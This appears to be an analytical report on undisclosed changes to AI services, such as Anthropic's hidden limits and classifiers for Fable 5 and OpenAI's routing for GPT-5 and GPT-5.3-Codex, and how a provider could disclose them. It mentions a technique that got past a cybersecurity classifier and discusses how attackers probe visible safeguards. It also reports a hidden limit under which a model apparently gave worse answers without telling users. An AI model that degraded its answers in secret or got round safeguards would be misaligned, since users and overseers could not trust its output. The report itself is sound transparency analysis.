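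For most users, the change in false positives matters more than the 99% figure. In its notice, Anthropic warned that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Anthropic also said the Amazon technique had given access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The update may therefore have affected ordinary programmers more than attackers.

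### The biology classifier

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions because it had not yet built a classifier that could reliably tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company later narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules with expert advice, created new training data to match, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

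That figure is an average, and the benefit varies by subject. People who ask about symptoms or laboratory results should see far fewer fallbacks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so a drug researcher might notice little difference.

The figure also does not show how common biology fallbacks were. Safeguards of all kinds triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. If biology fallbacks occurred in 2% of sessions, an 85% reduction would bring that to 0.3%.

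According to Anthropic's help page, the update took effect on its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". The page also cites false positive rates as of September 2026, so either these services were still waiting weeks later or Anthropic had not updated the line about them.

A hospital that uses Fable 5 through Bedrock therefore cannot tell from the help page when its service changed. Unless Anthropic or Amazon publishes that date elsewhere, the update will be silent for the hospital under the table's definition, though it was not silent for users of Anthropic's own apps.

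The table compares the three changes to Fable 5.

| Change | Effective date | Published effect | Version name for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits became visible | The week of 10 June, with no exact day | No figure | None |
| New cybersecurity classifier | 1 July on Anthropic's own services | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, with more false positives but no figure for them | None |
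| New biology classifier | 6 August on Anthropic's own services | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | None |

All three announcements named Fable 5 as the affected model. But different cloud services could have different classifiers on the same day, so a hospital that tested the biology safeguards in August has to record both the date and the service. If Anthropic numbered its classifiers and included the number with each block, the hospital could see which one it had tested.

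Anthropic also published a figure for only one effect of each change. For the cybersecurity classifier, it gave a figure for the attack the classifier blocked but none for harmless requests. For the biology classifier, it gave a figure for fallbacks but said only that the classifier would still usually catch harmful content. A provider can improve either figure by moving the threshold, but this worsens the other, so a useful notice would include both.

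### The changes released with Fable 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that there would be 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This was probably the August update announced again, since the figure is the same, and someone who read only this report could date the change almost four weeks late. If it was instead a second 85% cut, only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks would remain.

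Axios also reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. If a classifier blocks 100 requests and 30 of those blocks are false positives, cutting false positives by 60% removes 18 blocks, so total blocks fall by only 18%.

Part of this improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have different permissions for security work, a better result from Fable 5.1 does not necessarily mean that its weights are better at the task.

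### Why a provider might hide a safeguard

Anthropic defended the hidden limits by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard. Each block gives an attacker some information about what the classifier catches, so the provider needs a classifier that can withstand repeated attempts. Building one takes time, and until it is ready the provider may have to block many harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no clear signal, so the provider can target it more narrowly and release the model sooner. Anthropic later called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" but did not withdraw this reasoning.

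The argument is weaker when the targets are rival AI developers, because the hidden limits could have misled students more than the large laboratories they were meant to slow down. A large laboratory can run the same task on several models and notice that Fable 5 does unusually badly. A student with a small budget is less likely to make that comparison and may spend days on a flawed answer.

Hiding the limits also made mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to improve its classifiers. Users cannot report an intervention they do not know about, so the company would have received few complaints even if its estimate of 0.03% had been far too low.

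Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, told his followers it was "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Willison disliked the idea of a model that secretly gives worse answers to hold back research.

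Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Making the limits visible does not answer these objections, because Fable 5 still won't do the work.

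*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to build competing models, but that hiding the limits from users was a serious mistake.

### Announcing a change without helping attackers

Anthropic published the date and general scope of its August biology update but not the full rules or the threshold, so attackers learned little from the announcement. Disclosing that a classifier has become looser could encourage attackers to try again, but regular users would soon notice the change anyway.

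A provider has a better reason to delay a notice when it is fixing a weakness on several cloud services. If it announces the fix when only half of them have it, attackers learn that the others may still be vulnerable. The provider could wait until every service has the new classifier and then publish the date for each one. The delay should have a limit, perhaps a few weeks. This reason would not have applied to the biology update, because the services that had not yet received it still had the stricter classifier.

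A provider can also let an auditor examine details that it does not want to publish, although this would not replace a public notice. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company has also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. An auditor with enough access could check how many harmless requests a classifier blocks, or whether a hidden limit really affects only 0.03% of traffic.

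Providers can also make visible safeguards harder to probe. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before Fable 5 answers, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. At launch it also required 30 days of data retention for all Fable 5 traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Ordinary users may therefore be charged for a mistaken block or have to let the company store their data. They can find out about these drawbacks, but they could not tell when a hidden limit had weakened an answer.

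## Changes to routing

A router chooses which model answers a request. A provider can therefore change the answers people get by changing the router's rules, even if the models stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall include an undisclosed change to a routing policy among their examples of silent updates. Fable 5 uses routing to fall back to an Opus model, but providers also route requests to save money or time.

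### The router, its policy and the model that answered

A provider can disclose that a router exists, what policy it follows, and which model answered a particular request. For example, a chatbot might use a strong model for some questions and one that is cheaper to run for others. If the provider discloses on its help page only that "answers may come from different models", a nurse who asks about doses knows there is a router but not which model answers her questions.

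The provider could instead publish the policy, such as sending questions of fewer than 50 words to the cheap model. This would also reveal that a router exists, but not which model answered the nurse's question this morning, because the software may have failed or the cheap model may have been down. Or the provider could print the model's name under each answer and publish nothing else. The nurse would know which model answered, but not why, or whether the same question would go to the same model tomorrow.

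A silent update is a change, so under the definition a provider must disclose changes to its routing policy, with the affected version and the date, but doesn't have to publish the whole policy. Adding a router to a service that had none also counts as a change. A notice such as "Since 2 May, version 3.2 has sent more short questions to our smaller model" is enough, even if it doesn't give the word limit for a short question.

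A routing decision under an unchanged policy does not change the system, and neither does a single block by a classifier, so the definition does not require a label on each answer.

Labels can't replace the notice either. If the nurse first sees the cheap model's name on 3 May, she can't tell whether the policy changed or her question was shorter than usual. A researcher who tested the chatbot in April and then stopped will never see the new labels. The sentence on the help page is no substitute for the notice, because it is true under every policy.

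### When a weaker model gets more of the requests

A change in routing can be hard to see in an average. Suppose the strong model solves 80% of a set of tasks and the weak one 70%, and the provider raises the share of requests it sends to the weak model from 2% to 10%. The average score was

0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 70 = 79.8

and becomes

0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 70 = 79.0

The average score falls by only 0.8 points, but scores on the requests newly routed to the weaker model fall by 10. At a million requests a day, the weaker model handles 80,000 more each day.

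How the router assigns requests determines which users are affected. If it sends random requests to the weak model, every user loses about 0.8 points on average and may never notice. If it sends every request from a few users to the weak model, those users lose the full 10 points on all their work and everyone else loses nothing.

A tester who knew only whether each task succeeded would need about 40,000 tasks in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If each answer had a truthful label, the tester could count the labels instead and would need only about 140 answers in each period. Labels therefore make a change in routing much easier to detect, although the definition doesn't require them.

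A rise in the share of questions sent to the weak model does not prove that the routing rule changed. If the rule sends questions about hacking to the weak model and a large security breach is in the news, more people will ask about hacking and the share will rise under the same rule.

### The GPT-5 router, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as several models under one name. A router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI disclosed the router at launch and said in general terms that the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard.

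OpenAI also said it would keep training the router on signals such as when users switched models manually. Like a model that learns continuously, a router trained this way may change how it routes requests without a release for the company to announce.

GPT-5's router broke down for part of launch day, which made the system seem "way dumber", as OpenAI's Sam Altman explained on X the next day. The models had not changed, but some people had got the wrong one.

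In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The adjustment is harder to classify because Altman announced it publicly and roughly when it happened, but didn't say which questions would now go to which model, and the router had no version number. By Zhu's standard for safety frameworks, this would be a partial announcement.

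### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "soon" begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said reasoning models could give more helpful answers in such cases.

Later that month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that OpenAI had started testing the new routing. He said that routing happened separately for each message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

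OpenAI had disclosed the router and the purpose of the policy more than three weeks before the explanation, but neither statement gave the day the routing began. Someone who sent emotional questions to GPT-4o in the second half of September and studied the answers could not tell from them which ones came from GPT-4o. Under the table definition, the change was silent at least until 27 September, and arguably afterwards, because "soon" and "started testing" are not effective dates. Under the text definition, the change was probably not silent, because of the 2 September announcement.

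The two statements also differ in scope. Turley said the routing applied to sensitive and emotional topics, which come up in far more conversations than signs of acute distress do. A user who read only the first statement might not have expected the routing to affect a chat about a break-up.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

The best-documented case involves Codex, OpenAI's set of programming tools. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI was holding back full API access.

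#### What OpenAI announced at launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) warned that the company might automatically route some requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the same safeguard but did not name the weaker model. Both documents are dated 5 February, but only an archived copy could prove that the sentence naming GPT-5.2 was there that day.

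If it was, the rerouting was not a silent update. OpenAI had publicly named both models, given the reason, and applied the policy from launch day.

The launch post described the routing as a decision about requests and didn't mention that OpenAI was also making decisions about accounts. OpenAI told users in *Cyber Safety*, an undated help page, that affected accounts could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies people's identity. A programmer whose account had been flagged could therefore lose the model even for work unrelated to security, such as changing the colour of a button. OpenAI did mention in the system card that it might restrict an account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, but few readers would take that to include such work.

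The loss depended heavily on the task. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 tied at 70.9% on a test of professional office work. On a test of operating a desktop computer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 37.9%.

OpenAI also wrote on the help page that it planned to change the routing policy by replacing account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases, but it gave no effective date. On 30 April, Vaughan (2026) described the system in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post that relies on OpenAI's documentation. He wrote that the system rerouted individual requests, and whole accounts only after repeated flags. This suggests that OpenAI had made at least part of the change by then, though Vaughan does not say when the rules changed.

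#### What users found

On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and posted the result in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News thread. The response's model field, which is meant to name the model that answered, contained gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. A later comment in the thread reports that the rerouting had come back even after identity verification.

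The program had shown no notice, so "silently" in the title is accurate about the individual decision, though not about the policy.

The system also flagged people it should not have. A commenter at the time attributed some of the flags to a bug that OpenAI appeared to have fixed, but gave no dates or numbers. If the bug existed, it should count separately from the announced policy. OpenAI had told users that it would reroute requests with elevated risk, which does not cover a fault that reroutes people who have done nothing risky. If the fault appeared after launch, it was a silent update until OpenAI publicly named the affected model and gave the dates.

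Some wrong flags were likely even without a bug. In the system card, OpenAI describes two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rates how dangerous it is. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, the second stage caught 77.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. These percentages can't be applied to ordinary traffic, where most cases are easier but dangerous requests are much rarer. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

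Vaughan lists reports of false alarms from programmers who were handling browser cookies, preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, or tidying up a user interface. On its help page, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. Without a starting figure, outsiders could not tell if that share later rose, for example from 2% to 10%.

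#### When the notices came

OpenAI added notices inside the product only after users had begun to complain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 12 February | A user finds GPT-5.2 in the model field |
| 16 February | A developer adds a warning to the Codex code for each turn that goes to the fallback model |
| 17 February | Developers add a separate notification that other programs can read |
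| 18 February | Version 0.104.0 of the command-line tool reduces false warnings |

The entry for 16 February comes from *codex-api* (2026), a copy of part of the tool's source code. The warning explained the switch to GPT-5.2 and directed users to the verification programme. Not every user necessarily saw the warning that day. According to OpenAI's help page, the messages appeared first in a test version of the command-line tool, and other versions of Codex would follow "in the next few days".

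So at least 11 days passed between the launch and the first warnings. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a statement, written as if by the company, saying that notices were coming. The thread does not show who wrote the statement, so it may not be genuine.

The wording of a notice also affects whether users realize they have been switched to a different model. Vaughan quotes a banner telling users that their conversations have several flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that "responses may take longer". Someone who saw only that banner would expect a delay but not a change of model.

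### Do providers disclose the route in API responses?

Abraham and Bucknall did not measure routing because, they said, none of the providers in their sample discloses route assignment in API responses. The Codex case contradicts the broadest reading of this claim, since OpenAI is in the sample.

The user's log contained a response that named GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's help page also told users they could see the responding model in API request logs. The code in *Feat: add model reroute notification* shows that the notification added on 17 February gives more detail, with separate fields for the original model, the new model and the reason for the reroute. The only reason listed at that point was high-risk cyber activity, but the developers meant the format to be general enough for later uses such as managing capacity.

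The statement can still be defended on a narrower reading:

- Abraham and Bucknall looked at standard API access, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not generally available through OpenAI's API at launch. The Codex tools are a separate product.
- The Codex program creates the notification itself, after comparing the model it requested with the model named by the server. It is not part of the server's response.
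- The model field names only the model. It does not show which rule applied, or which data centre, chip or software build handled the request. Anthropic's misrouted Sonnet 4 requests of August 2025 reached the right model on the wrong servers, so a model name would not have exposed the fault.

It would be more accurate to say that no provider in the sample discloses the full route, but OpenAI has disclosed which model answered in at least one product. Abraham and Bucknall were still sensible not to score routing, because a model name on some responses would not have let them compare nine companies' routing policies.

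OpenAI handles suspicious requests differently in its regular API. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may return an error with the code cyber_policy or temporarily suspend access. A developer can't mistake an error for an answer from the requested model, so each decision is visible. A tester who monitored only the API would therefore have missed the Codex rerouting.

According to the same page, the model behind an alias can change for approved security customers and depends on the customer's access. Two companies could therefore send the same model name on the same day and reach different models. A complete notice of a change would have to include the affected customers, the version and the date.

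### Why the model field is only the provider's assertion

The model field is text that the provider's software writes into the response. Nothing connects it to the calculations that produced the answer, so a server could copy the model name from the customer's request and then pass the request to any model. Abraham and Bucknall therefore call the field "provider-asserted".

The field can also be misleading by accident. OpenAI's servers sent Codex two labels, one in the header (the technical information that comes before a response) and one in the response body. The first version of the warning could use either. About 20 hours later, OpenAI's developers stopped checking the label in the body because it was causing false warnings, according to *Commit graph* (2026) and the release notes in GitClear's *Codex* (2026). The two labels could therefore differ for the same response, and the developers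 considered the header the reliable source of the model's short name.

The user's log of 12 February showed the label in the body, a label OpenAI soon stopped relying on. The log is still good evidence of rerouting, because a difference in how one model's name is written would not normally make GPT-5.3-Codex appear as a dated snapshot of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI had announced this substitution.

A label that names a weaker model is also more believable than one that names the model the customer paid for, because a dishonest provider would have a reason to label a GPT-5.2 answer "GPT-5.3-Codex" but little reason to do the reverse.

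Even an accurate model name may not identify the exact build. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists only one snapshot, which has the same undated name as the alias. If OpenAI replaced the build behind that name, the model field would stay the same.

A tester can partly check a model label by sending the same prompts directly to the named model and comparing the answers statistically, though differences in the system prompt may affect the comparison. Only hardware attestation that covered both the router and the models could confirm that the named model produced the answer. Vaughan notes that Codex records changes of model in its session files, so a company can check afterwards which model is supposed to have done the work.

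### Reasons for routing and reasons for silence

The most obvious reason for routing is cost, because many questions don't need an expensive model. If the weak model in the earlier example costs a tenth as much to run as the strong one, raising its share from 2% to 10% cuts the provider's total cost by about 7%. A provider might not want competitors to know the exact share, but that isn't a reason to withhold the fact that the policy changed on 2 May. The provider also saves more if customers don't notice, so it is badly placed to decide alone that the change is too small to mention.

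To keep responses fast, a busy service can move requests to smaller models and back from minute to minute, so a notice for each shift would be useless. The provider can instead publish its routing rule once, for instance that it uses the smaller model when waiting times exceed ten seconds, and announce changes to the rule, such as lowering the limit to five seconds.

Routing also keeps a service running when something breaks. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) reported errors from the company that supplied GPT-5.3-Codex to Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. GitHub opened the incident on its status page at 16:03 UTC and wrote at 16:39 that it was automatically rerouting traffic. A dated status message during the incident seems adequate notice, since nobody can announce a failure in advance. But GitHub did not say where it was sending the traffic, so users could not tell whether they were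 getting the same model from another supplier or a different model.

The strongest reason for keeping routing changes secret is safety, since details of a safeguard can help attackers. But a company can withhold those details and still disclose the routing. At the Codex launch, OpenAI named the risk and the fallback model without publishing the detection rules.

The security argument hardly applies to sensitive conversations, where the user is in distress and not attacking anything. OpenAI had already told the public about the switch on 2 September, so adding the day it began would not have made it easier for users to avoid the switch by hiding their distress, which is another argument a provider could make against disclosure.
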